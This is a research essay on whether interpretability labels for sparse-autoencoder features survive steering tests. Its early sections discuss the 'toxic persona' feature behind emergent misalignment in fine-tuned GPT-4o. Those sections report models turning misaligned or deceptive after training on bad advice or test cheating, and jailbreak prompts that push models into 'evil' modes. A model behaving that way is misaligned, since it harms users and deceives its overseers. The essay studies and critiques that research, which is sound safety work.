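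OpenAI says that steered answers are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly at strengths high enough to cause misalignment, and that adding a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning. The 10% limit on incoherence keeps the worst of these answers out of the results. The researchers also resampled answers that the grader labeled incoherent, off-topic, satirical or a refusal, so a garbled answer shouldn't count as a misaligned one.

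OpenAI then turned the feature down in the fine-tuned models. It reports that this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but suppressed it less completely in the model trained on bad legal advice. Either something besides this feature contributes to the second model's behaviour, or this single intervention was too crude to remove all the misalignment.

Wang and colleagues don't report steering with random directions. Their screening is a partial substitute, since they steered the model equally far along 1,000 different directions and feature #10 had the strongest effect. But all 1,000 were features whose activation had increased with fine-tuning.

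### Natural activation and the use claim

The original GPT-4o might respond to steering along the toxic persona direction even if the fine-tuned models never used that direction when they misbehaved on their own. Comparing the models partly addresses this gap. Without any steering, the rise in feature #10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tuned models from the aligned ones across all the fields tested. For the most important features, activations on a single question were enough to tell the two groups apart accurately. Questions from the misalignment test worked better for this than ordinary instructions.

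Natural activation alone wouldn't establish the use claim either, since a feature can accompany a behaviour without causing it. Steering #10 down reduces an activation that fine-tuning had increased, and the misbehaviour weakens, whereas it should have changed little if #10 merely accompanied it. The two results together are much stronger evidence than either alone.

The perfect separation is partly due to how they chose the feature. They ranked features by how much their activation rose in nine misaligned models, so feature #10 had to be more active in those models than in the original. It didn't have to stay low in the models fine-tuned on correct answers, so its low activation there is informative. But with 2.1 million features to search, some would separate a modest number of models by luck.

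Some tests used models that were not used in the ranking. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data, the feature's activation rose substantially at 5% incorrect examples, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above 0% only at 25% incorrect examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's activation also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating on coding tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

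Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early warning. But in the same results, the feature's activation could rise without producing the behaviour it is supposed to cause. The misbehaviour may appear only above some level of activation, or the feature may, at low levels, reflect only bad training data. When the researchers retrained the misaligned code model on correct health advice, its misalignment score fell to 0.5%, but the feature's activation stayed above its original level. This fits the first explanation at least as well as the second.

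To test why fine-tuning would raise this feature, they also turned it up in the original model and measured how well the model predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Training rewards better predictions, so raising the feature is a direct way for a model to fit bad advice. This makes it more plausible that the fine-tuned models rely on the feature, although the evidence still comes from steering.

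After fine-tuning on some human-written answers, by contrast, GPT-4o scored as misaligned but was often incoherent, and feature #10 was barely active. One of those human-written answers, about keeping a neighbour off the lawn, recommended urinating on it every morning to assert dominance. Wang and colleagues think the misalignment after this fine-tuning is a separate effect. If so, some answers can be graded as misaligned without the feature, and the use claim holds only for the kind of misalignment that synthetic bad advice causes.

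A stricter test would set the feature back to its level before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues express steering strengths relative to the length of the whole activation vector, not to the feature's natural range, so we can't tell whether steering against the feature returned it to that level or pushed it far below.

### Sarcasm, villains and harmful text

Many of the ten features that steer GPT-4o towards misalignment have labels that don't mention malice, such as "sarcasm in fiction", "understatement" and "scathing review". Misaligned output under steering is therefore weak evidence for the word "toxic" in the "toxic persona" label.

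The researchers did more to distinguish #10 from the sarcasm features. They found that the decoder directions of the ten features are much more similar to each other than those of random features, but not equivalent. They also steered with each feature on a broader set of questions. The toxic persona feature (#10) made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors. The "sarcasm/satire" feature (#31) did cause factual errors, and "sarcasm in fiction" (#55) was the most effective at producing satirical or absurd answers. "Sarcasm" would therefore be a poor label for #10.

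The natural activations are consistent with this. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice activated #31 and #55, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate the "understatement" feature. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more satirical answers. Still, no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model.

A toxic character is harder to distinguish from a parody of one. The researchers describe the steered answers as "comically" evil, and the grader is instructed not to excuse a harmful answer because it looks like a joke, so both would get the same misalignment score.

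"Villainous fiction" is too narrow a label, because the airmen and the sexist remarks in the top texts are real. Two other features among the ten cover conflict in fan fiction and various kinds of fictional narration, and both steered the model less strongly towards misalignment. This evidence doesn't rule out a label such as "quotations from nasty people", which covers both fiction and fact and doesn't imply a persona.

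If the feature represented harmful content in general, all jailbreaks should activate it about equally. The AUROC of 0.93 between persona jailbreaks and other jailbreaks is evidence against this, unless prompt length explains it. Because both groups involve misbehaviour, this comparison holds harm roughly constant and tests the "persona" part of the label. Testing the "toxic" part requires comparing villains with vivid but harmless characters, such as a cheerful pirate. If the pirate activated the feature as strongly as a villain, "role-play" would be the better label. A neutral encyclopedia entry on a massacre would also be a useful test, because it contains harm without a toxic speaker.

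The paper's short description of #10, "toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships", matches the texts that activate it, while the name in OpenAI's post, "misaligned persona", is closer to its effect on the answers. Wang and colleagues chose "persona" because the feature responds to situations that involve distinct characters, and they interpret it as representing a simulated character with consistent traits. Their controls rule out sarcasm fairly well and weaken the case that the feature represents general harmfulness, but they don't establish that it represents a whole character rather than a style of speech.

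### Features that restore the assistant

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the features whose activations fell most after fine-tuning. Increasing the activations of some of these features in the misaligned models restored good behaviour. Steering with #-1, the feature with the largest fall, had the strongest effect and brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models.

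GPT-5 first labeled #-1 "explanatory content", based on web documents. In chats, however, the feature fires most strongly on the marker that opens every assistant reply, and weakly on the word "ChatGPT" in the system prompt. OpenAI therefore renamed it the "assistant persona".

This follow-up weakens one part of the argument for the toxic persona label. Turning up features labeled "sad news" and "formal documentation" also re-aligned the models, though with more incoherence, and this effect would be hard to predict from the labels. Re-aligning a model by steering a feature is therefore poor evidence of what the feature means, though it can be good evidence that the feature affects the model's behavior.

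In the original GPT-4o, turning up the toxic persona feature made the model misaligned, but turning down many of the best re-aligning features had only a limited effect. OpenAI describes the persona features as active drivers of misalignment and the re-aligning features as protective.

### Similar features in open models

An Anthropic Fellows project had started similar work in May 2025. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) describes SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that include features for an evil persona, fictional villains, manipulation and sarcasm. The Llama "evil persona" feature fires on jailbreaks that tell the model to act evil, and steering with it made the model write plans for nuclear meltdowns.

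Another Llama feature responds to "AntiGPT" jailbreaks, which tell the model to do the opposite of what it normally would. Someone who saw only those prompts might label it a rebellious persona, but it also fires on text about opposites and antonyms in general. Looking at a wider sample of texts revealed this, while steering with the feature on questions about world domination might not have.

The researchers were surprised that the features chosen as relevant to misalignment in Llama also rose considerably after fine-tuning on good data, though less than after bad data. Natural activation was therefore a less clear signal in Llama than in GPT-4o. Setting ten such features to zero in each misaligned model significantly reduced misalignment without making the models incoherent, but some misaligned answers remained. Setting features to zero is closer to a test of the use claim than a large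 push downwards.

In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the comparison on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using the usual order of reading labels before steering. From the features whose activations had changed most, they used the labels to choose about 30 candidates per model, such as features for jailbreaks, deception or refusal. When steered, about 20% of the candidates made a well-behaved model misaligned, though the refusal features would not be expected to. In the three models with reported averages, the chosen features caused misaligned answers at best rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, compared with 0.2% or less for features drawn at random from the same pool. The labels clearly carried some information about the features' effects, though most candidates did little.

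The closest match to the GPT-4o feature was in Gemma 3 27B. This feature fires on attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode, and steering with it produced a self-proclaimed "harmful assistant". At its best strength, steering made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Steering can evidently make a model more misaligned than the training that raises the feature naturally. We therefore can't infer from the size of a steering effect how much the feature contributes to a fine-tuned model's behaviour.

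Vetter and colleagues also found that features with a larger natural rise didn't steer better. The features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to suppress it across all the fine-tuned models when turned down. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o did well on all three measures, which were natural rise, causing misalignment, and suppressing it. This makes it an unusually good case, and Wang and colleagues had searched for a feature like that.

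### Does the persona explain all of it?

Researchers can suppress emergent misalignment without an SAE or a label. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* uses a direction computed as an average difference between activations. The researchers took this direction from a model trained on bad medical advice and removed it from a model trained on bad advice about extreme sports, which cut the second model's misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5%. This supports the idea that different kinds of bad training data act through something shared, but it can't show whether the shared part is a persona.

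Drake and Eberstadt (2026) moved a persona direction from Qwen2.5 into another model that shared only pre-training with the first. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% with random directions. Removing the direction from one misaligned model reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, so a single direction is an incomplete explanation there too.

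*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accepts that fine-tuning shifts a model towards malicious characters, but proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's general ability to keep characters distinct and coherent. If so, "toxic persona" could be an accurate label for feature #10 and still describe only part of what went wrong in the fine-tuned models.

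## An "AI self-disclaimer" feature at different strengths

OpenAI's researchers settled on one steering strength for each of their best persona features. Many others choose a strength by trial and error, which can make results brittle, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that even if the chosen strength works, the result at another strength might have changed the feature's label.

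The usual check, steering one feature at one typical strength, fills a single cell of a larger table that they call the steering grid. Each column is a steering strength, from strongly negative to strongly positive. Each row is what the experimenter steers with, which can be the labeled feature alone, several features together, or random directions that distort the model's activations by the same amount.

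Their test case is a quirk of small chat models, which keep using the same few words when people ask them open questions such as "what fascinates you?" Qwen3-1.7B used at least one of eight words, including "consciousness", "existence" and "meaning", in 81.7% of 2,000 such answers, but only 0.3% of answers about recipes and car repairs. The researchers ranked SAE features by how much more active they were on the introspective answers, and labeled each feature based on the answers that activated it most.

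Steering added a multiple of the feature's unit-length decoder direction at every token, including those in the prompt. The residual stream vector has an average length of about 840 in Qwen's answers, so a strength of 500 adds a vector more than half that long.

### Fewer disclaimers in both directions

One Qwen feature got the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it fires on answers that open with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers steered with it on eight questions about the model's nature, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled 12 answers to each.

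| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers caught by a loop detector | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Word variety relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Lexically intact answers | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer whether the feature was turned up or down, whereas a feature that simply produced disclaimers should produce at least as many when turned up. At +500, the model answered the question about sentience by saying it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". Introspective vocabulary rose from 0.62 to 15.2 words per 100. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the disclaimer and the contemplative voice are two forms of one direction at different strengths. They call such a change a mode switch if the text stays coherent where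 it happens.

Most of the text at +500 is incoherent, however. Only 12 of the 96 answers were lexically intact, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Most of the others began fluently and then repeated phrases such as "I ponder on the nature of". Steering did replace the disclaimers, but in most answers it replaced them with contemplative text that became incoherent.

### Measuring coherence

The loop detector in the table flags no problem at +500. It flags an answer only if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row or repeats a character 21 times in a row. It misses grammatical text that keeps reusing the same phrases.

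Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore added a measure of word variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. For example, "the cat saw the cat" scores 3/5, or 0.6. They divide the average score of the steered answers by that of unsteered answers to the same prompts. They call an answer lexically intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and its own variety is at least 0.60. They chose these thresholds by inspection and haven't compared them with human ratings.

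Another common measure is how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Here $p$ is the unsteered model's probability for each token $w_t$, given the text before it. Rejecting text that scores too high would filter out the wrong outputs here. One steered feature produced strings like ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings", which scored only 1.3 times the unsteered value because repetition is easy to predict. The contemplative answers scored 6.8 times the unsteered value. A cutoff of twice the unsteered value would accept the incoherent strings and reject the contemplative answers, whose voice had changed.

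Some researchers use better checks than loop detectors. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) required a minimum share of unique tokens and excluded a steering strength that broke coherence. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes searching for the greatest strength at which a language model still judges the output coherent.

These checks matter because a steered behavior normally rises and then falls as strength increases. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), expression of the intended trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The rise and fall of the disclaimers is therefore weak evidence of a second mode unless the text past the peak is readable.

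Two other Qwen features illustrate the difference. The researchers measured how often answers to six prompts, three introspective and three practical, contained a philosophy word.

| Feature label | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans creating art | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Metaphysical questions | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |

The art feature's effect rises almost steadily with steering strength. The metaphysics feature's effect appears to reverse at +1000 because the model had broken down, as the loop detector caught 88.9% of those answers. Neither result is much evidence for or against the label "humans creating art", because the researchers counted words about philosophy.

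### A cleaner case in Gemma

The same procedure found a feature in Gemma 2 2B labeled "AI self-disclaimer plus human-comparison". For each strength, the table uses 36 answers to three introspective prompts. An answer counts as having a "we" voice if its first three sentences contain at least two first-person plural pronouns and more of these than first-person singular ones.

| Strength | −400 | −200 | −100 | 0 | +200 | +400 |
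|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 2.8% | 61.1% | 77.8% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 55.6% |
| Answers with a "we" voice | 100% | 100% | 86.1% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |

At a steering strength of −200, word variety was 98% of its unsteered value, 88.9% of the answers were lexically intact, and the loop detector found no loops. The model's voice clearly changed without its output breaking down, and measuring only disclaimers would miss this change.

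It is less clear that the result counts against the label. Turning down a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, and it did. Turning it up left the disclaimer rate at 97.2% until the text broke down at +400. The claim about the feature's effect therefore holds as far as this experiment can test it.

Every answer at −200 had a "we" voice, including the 61.1% with a disclaimer, so the "we" voice also didn't simply replace the disclaimers, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suggest. It looks more like an off-target effect than a second mode. Alternatively, the feature might represent speaking as a single "I". Gemma's disclaimers typically do this ("As a large language model, I don't..."), so the feature would fire on them, and turning it down could produce "we". To test this label, we could check whether the feature also fires on text where people say "I" without disclaiming anything.

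### New labels from the same feature

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also asked two new labellers, separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7, to label the Qwen disclaimer feature. Each saw the four answers that activated the feature most and wasn't told where they came from. One wrote "introspective self-reflection on personal thoughts, growth, and purpose" and the other wrote almost the same. Neither mentioned disclaimers, although half of the answers opened with one.

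Those labels predict the contemplative voice at +500 quite well, so the simplest explanation of the Qwen result may be that "AI self-disclaimer" described the activating texts poorly. Steering at several strengths still helped expose the mistake, because someone who had steered only at −1000 would have seen disclaimers drop from 87.5% to 3.1% and taken the label as confirmed.

When the labellers saw 12 steered answers instead, both wrote "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". The researchers consider this label more informative about the feature's causal role. But the labellers probably wrote "any topic" because the steered answers included replies about soup and car engines, whereas the activating ones came only from introspective prompts.

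All of these labels are also based on the model's answers to a few prompts rather than on a large collection of text, the usual source. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary web text might have revealed the contemplative side of the feature without any steering.

### Steering three features at once

The second row of the grid steers several features together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added up the unit directions of three Qwen features, labeled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos", and multiplied the sum by the steering strength. The directions are nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so the length of the sum is

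$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)} \approx 1.91$$

At a strength of −500, the steering vector therefore has a length of about 955, almost twice that of a single feature at the same strength.

Turning down any one of the three features to −500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. Turning down all three produced a recipe called "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", with "Vc. 100+" in place of real quantities. The text kept the layout of a recipe but lost much of the content. The researchers conclude that the features can substitute for each other, but that the model needs at least some of them to write sensible content.

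The experiment doesn't establish that the model needs these three features. The researchers selected them because they are much more active on introspective answers than on practical ones. On a recipe, pushing such a feature to −500 therefore does far more than switch it off, as with the negative clamp on Anthropic's code-error feature. Setting all three to zero would better test whether the model uses them.

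Part of the joint effect also comes from the longer push. At +500, steering with all three features put philosophy words into 88.9% of practical answers, while steering with the philosophy-of-mind feature alone put them into none. At +1000, a push similar in length to the joint one, that feature alone put them into 55.6%.

### Random directions and unrelated features

To separate direction from length, the researchers measured the ratio of the residual stream vector's length after steering to its length before, and the cosine between the two vectors. Steering the three features at −500 gave a ratio of 1.50 and a cosine of 0.64. Random directions at −1000 gave 1.58 and 0.64.

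They generated 2,400 answers using 50 random directions. They counted an answer as containing placeholder text if it had at least two capitalised codes in brackets or a quantity like "Vc. 100+". Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the three features turned down, and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. Three of those six contained only ordinary abbreviations in brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)". With the philosophy feature alone at −1000, placeholder text appeared in 1 of 90 answers.

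The researchers tested whether any three features with content would have the same effect. They used five other sets of three features that are active on practical answers but have little to do with the philosophical vocabulary, and matched them to the original set on length and on how close to perpendicular the directions were. None of the 360 answers contained placeholder text.

These comparisons are good evidence that the original three directions cause a distinctive kind of damage, but not that they cause more damage overall. The loop detector caught 4.2% of answers with the original three, 8.5% with random directions and between 8.3% and 54.2% with the unrelated sets. The placeholder count is biased toward the original three, because one of its patterns, "Vc. 100+", matches text that those features produced. None of the features' labels suggest made-up codes in a soup recipe, so the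 damage does little to confirm what the features mean.

The results in other models are mixed. In Gemma, turning up three features together to +200 made the model loop in 58.3% of practical answers, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same length. In Llama 3.1 8B, turning down three features together caused loops in 20.8% of practical answers. One of the three alone, at a matching length, caused them in 12.5% and reduced word variety just as much, while random directions caused none. The Llama result supports the claim that feature directions do more damage than random ones, but not the claim that combining the features has an effect beyond that of length. The Llama SAE was trained on the chat model itself, while the Qwen and Gemma SAEs were trained on base models.

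### A search through 50 features

One clear example in Gemma and one partial example in Qwen don't show how common mode switches are. In July 2026, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen set a rule for detecting them before generating 12,000 answers with the 50 top-ranked Qwen features. The rule required the rate of a feature's typical words to fall at least 30 points below its peak, with few loops and an NLL below twice the unsteered value.

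The rule picked out only the feature that produced the comma-separated word salad. Of the others, 38 changed steadily or hardly at all, and 11 broke down. The rule missed the disclaimer feature because its typical words became more common at +500, not less, and its NLL was too high.

The researchers then ranked the steered outputs by how much their vocabulary had changed and had two verifiers examine each of the top ten. The verifiers, instructed to reject candidates by default, judged all ten degenerate. The ten included outputs from the art feature that had served as an example of steady, coherent change. They probably also included the disclaimer feature's output at +500, which ranked second by this measure.

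The researchers attribute the failure to Qwen, which starts repeating phrases at the strengths where its voice changes. That is plausible because Gemma steered at −200 and Llama steered with one feature at +10 both kept their normal word variety. But the researchers haven't run the search on either of those models, and all three models are small. We therefore don't know how often a second strength would change a label in a model that stays coherent under stronger steering.

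### Equal length is not equal strength

A push of length 500 might change the output a lot in one direction and barely at all in another, depending on how sensitive later layers are to each direction.

The choice of random directions also affects the comparison. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared uniformly random directions with ones drawn to match how real activations vary, and found that the matched directions changed the model's predictions more. SAE features always had a larger effect than uniformly random directions, but whether they had a larger effect than the matched ones depended on the SAE. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used uniformly random directions, so part of the gap they found could be due to the weaker baseline.

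Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead match interventions by how much they change the model's predictions on neutral prompts. They measure this with the KL divergence, which is zero if steering leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart. For a small push of size $c$ along direction $v$,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\,v^{\top}Fv$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. If $v^{\top}Fv$ is 4 for one direction and 1 for another, the second needs twice the push for the same KL.

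They applied this to a steering vector (not an SAE feature) that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. At equal KL, none of 320 random directions had as large an effect as the vector, but their average effect was 26.5% as large. Directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the vector had 73% of its effect. A direction that beats random ones is therefore better than most, but many other directions may work nearly as well.

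In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (October 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed that the choice between length and KL can change an experiment's result. They took pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects, copied the values of a fixed group of SAE features from one sentence to the other, and checked whether the model switched between "is" and "are". They did this once with the encoder's activations and once with recalculated activations that reconstructed the model's state at least as well.

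On 304 new inputs in Llama 3.1 8B, the effects of the encoder's version and the alternative differed by 0.181 logits on average when the researchers matched the versions' total length, and by 0.021 when they matched KL. The encoder's version switched the answer on 175 inputs. The length-matched alternative failed to switch 11 of these, while the KL-matched one switched them all. A researcher who matched only the lengths might have concluded that the alternative feature values worked differently.

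Matching by KL sometimes works less well than matching by length. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", matching the length separately at each token left a gap of 0.012 logits, compared with 0.047 for KL. Matching by KL also uses the model's output on the input being tested, including the probabilities of the two answers. When Zhang and colleagues left the two answer words out of the match, the average gap on 40 gender inputs was 0.139 logits, larger than the 0.089 without any matching.

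They also compared a group of six features chosen for their effect on grammatical agreement with one random group of six. They weakened the agreement group until both groups changed the output by the same small KL. The agreement group then moved the answer 0.730 logits in the expected direction, and the random group moved it 0.098. Matching the groups by KL tests what the features do more directly than matching them by length, because both groups disturb the predictions equally and only one mostly affects the grammar. But the matching worked on only 25 of 34 inputs, and at this low strength neither group switched any answers.

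## Random directions and models with known features

Comparing a feature with random directions helps estimate how often a steering test would succeed if the feature's label were wrong. Without that rate, we can't tell how strongly a success supports the label.

In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 labels are right, and steering succeeds for 90% of the right ones. If it also succeeds for 10% of the wrong ones, 450 of the 500 successes come from right labels, so a success raises the probability that a label is right from 0.5 to 0.9. If it succeeds for 60% of the wrong ones, 450 of the 750 successes come from right labels, and a success raises the probability only to 0.6. A failure lowers the probability in both cases, to 0.1 in the first and 0.2 in the second.

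How often a wrong label passes a steering test depends partly on how it is wrong. The label "Morocco" on a feature that stands for "mor" will pass more often than a label on a feature that stands for nothing. Researchers have studied the second kind of error by replacing parts of an SAE with random values, and both kinds by building artificial models whose true features they know.

### How RAVEL scores an edit

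The main experiment with random values used *RAVEL*, a causal-editing test that Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced to compare interpretability methods. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adapted it for *SAEBench*, a collection of SAE benchmarks.

The test uses facts about things such as cities. The model reads "Paris is in the country of", and the SAE encodes the residual stream at the token "Paris" and, from another sentence, at "Tokyo". The researchers replace some of Paris's feature activations with Tokyo's, decode the result and let the model continue. If the copied features carry the country and nothing else, the model should now answer "Japan" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

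To choose which features to copy, Karvonen and colleagues train a mask, which is a yes-or-no switch for each feature. Training adjusts the switches on example edits. The final score averages two rates:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

Cause is how often the edit changes the intended attribute to the other city's value, and Iso is how often the other attributes stay the same. An edit that changes the country in 60% of cases and preserves the other attributes in 80% scores 0.7.

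This test improves on clamping by copying activations that the model produces on real text and by penalising side effects. Huang and colleagues point out that most interventions instead set values that no input would ever produce. But an edit that changes nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, so it scores about 0.5, which is the baseline for judging other scores.

### SAEs with frozen parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could learn less. The frozen-decoder version keeps its decoder directions at their random starting values and trains only the rest. The frozen-encoder version keeps its random encoder weights. The soft-frozen version lets each decoder direction move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above. If the RAVEL benchmark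 measured whether an SAE had learned real features, the ordinary SAEs should score much higher than the other three.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with at least 160 features active on an average token, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74, the frozen-decoder SAEs 0.57 to 0.62, and the soft-frozen SAEs up to 0.78. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that success at causal editing can't be used to tell learned features from a large set of random directions that happens to cover the space well.

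They also ran the test on another layer and another model. The table shows averages over three seeds for one SAE design (BatchTopK) with 160 active features.

| SAE | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | Llama 3 8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 | 0.512 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.728 | 0.509 | 0.519 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.641 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.554 | 0.493 | 0.491 |

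In the last two columns, all the scores are close to 0.5. The frozen SAEs nearly match the trained ones there, mostly because none of the SAEs does much better than leaving the model unchanged. That is a poor result for SAEs, and it makes those columns useless for comparing learned features with random ones.

In the first column, the frozen decoder scores 0.054 above 0.5 and the fully trained SAE scores 0.220 above it, so random directions achieved about a quarter of the gain. In the comparison across sparsity levels, which used one seed, they achieved between a third and a half. Noise in the test probably doesn't explain the gap between random and trained directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports five RAVEL runs on one public SAE for the same layer, with an average score of 0.706 and a standard deviation of 0.001. So RAVEL can detect learned directions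 in this layer, even though random ones achieve part of the gain.

The claim that frozen SAEs match trained ones on editing rests on the soft-frozen version, and this version is less random than it sounds. Suppose a decoder direction starts at a random direction $r$, and a concept has a direction $u$ at right angles to it. Training can then move the decoder direction to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

which satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has almost no chance of lying within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of any starting direction. That rules out close alignment, but not the partial alignment in the equation. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine similarity of 0.31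 with the concept, the score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. The soft-frozen result shows that features can edit well without pointing exactly at a concept. It doesn't tell us how well meaningless features would do.

### Editing with many features and clamping one

Steering with several features at once can change one property without affecting others, even if none of the features means anything on its own. In a toy example, a model stores a city's country along one coordinate and its language along a second. Two random features have the decoder directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Raising both features by 1 adds (1.6, 0), which changes only the country. Raising the first alone by 2 adds (1.6, 1.2), which changes the country and the language.

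The mask in RAVEL searches for combinations like this. With 160 features active on each city's token, up to 320 could differ between Paris and Tokyo, so the mask has a huge number of subsets to choose from. Training on examples of successful edits also supplies information about what a country is, so individual features don't need to contain it. Huang and colleagues found that using more dimensions in an edit generally raises Cause and lowers Iso, so training has to find a subset that balances the two.

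Clamping one feature limits the choice to the directions in the SAE. Each of these SAEs for Gemma has 73,728 features. Among that many random directions, the closest to a given concept would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with it. Moving the model's activations one unit along the concept would then take a push of about ten units, nearly all of it in other directions. A random feature is therefore very unlikely to have produced Golden Gate Claude.

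The frozen-SAE result therefore applies to experiments that choose a group of features by how well the group edits the model, and then treat the members as features for the concept. It applies only indirectly to clamping a single labeled feature, because Korznikov and colleagues' four tests don't include this. A useful extension would be to label the features of a frozen-decoder SAE from their activating texts, clamp each one, and count how often the output matches the label.

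Random features from an ordinary SAE can change a model's answers. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) intervened on single features as models answered multiple-choice questions, comparing selected features with random ones that were also active. At the question and the options, the selected features changed the margin between answers by 0.187 on average, only 0.041 more than the random ones. At the final position, the random features had the larger effect (0.237 against 0.154). A test that counts any change in the answer as a success would therefore pass many features with irrelevant labels.

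### Features that match and never fire

Researchers can check an SAE against known features by training it on artificial activations. Korznikov and colleagues made 100-dimensional activation vectors by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known directions for each, using some directions much more often than others. They trained four SAE designs on these vectors. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the known directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well with features that don't match the ones that produced them.

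*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) went further and intervened on the matches. Bal trained a tiny network to compress 32 input numbers, most of them zero, into 8 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each input number is a true feature. The network learned a direction for each of 22 features and did not represent the other 10. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on the 8-dimensional activations, including a good one with 4 features active at a time and a deliberately degraded one with 13.

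For each of the 22 true features, Bal found the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction and ran two tests. The ablation test sets the SAE feature to zero on an input that contains only the true feature and measures how far the matching output falls. The steering test forces the SAE feature on for inputs without the true feature and measures how far the matching output rises. Specificity is the change in the matching output divided by the average change in the other outputs, so a value near 1 means that the intervention changed all the outputs about equally.

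The median ablation specificity was 169 in the good SAE but 0 in the degraded one, because 17 of the degraded SAE's 22 matched features never fired on 500 inputs that contained the true feature, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. The good SAE had two matched features that never fired, both with a cosine similarity above 0.9999. Bal writes in the abstract that the 17 passed the usual threshold for a match, a cosine similarity of 0.90, but identifies only one in the text that did. When Bal retrained both SAEs under stricter controls on randomness, 2 of the good SAE's 22 matches above the threshold never fired, and neither did 3 of the degraded SAE's 18.

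In the first run of the degraded SAE, the median steering specificity was 21, so at least 11 of the 22 features scored 21 or more. Only five of the 22 ever fired, so at least six of those 11 never fired and were useless as detectors, even though steering with them worked.

The clearest cases come from pairs of true features that point in nearly opposite directions. True features 1 and 8 have a cosine similarity of −0.9998, and the good SAE learned a single feature for both. That feature fires whenever true feature 1 is present and never for true feature 8, because activations can't be negative. Forcing it to a negative value still raises the output for true feature 8, with a specificity of 310. Across the two retrained SAEs, all five such cases had an ablation effect of zero and a steering specificity between 143 and 310. Someone who labeled the SAE feature only from the effect of negative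 steering would describe that effect correctly but misidentify what activates the feature.

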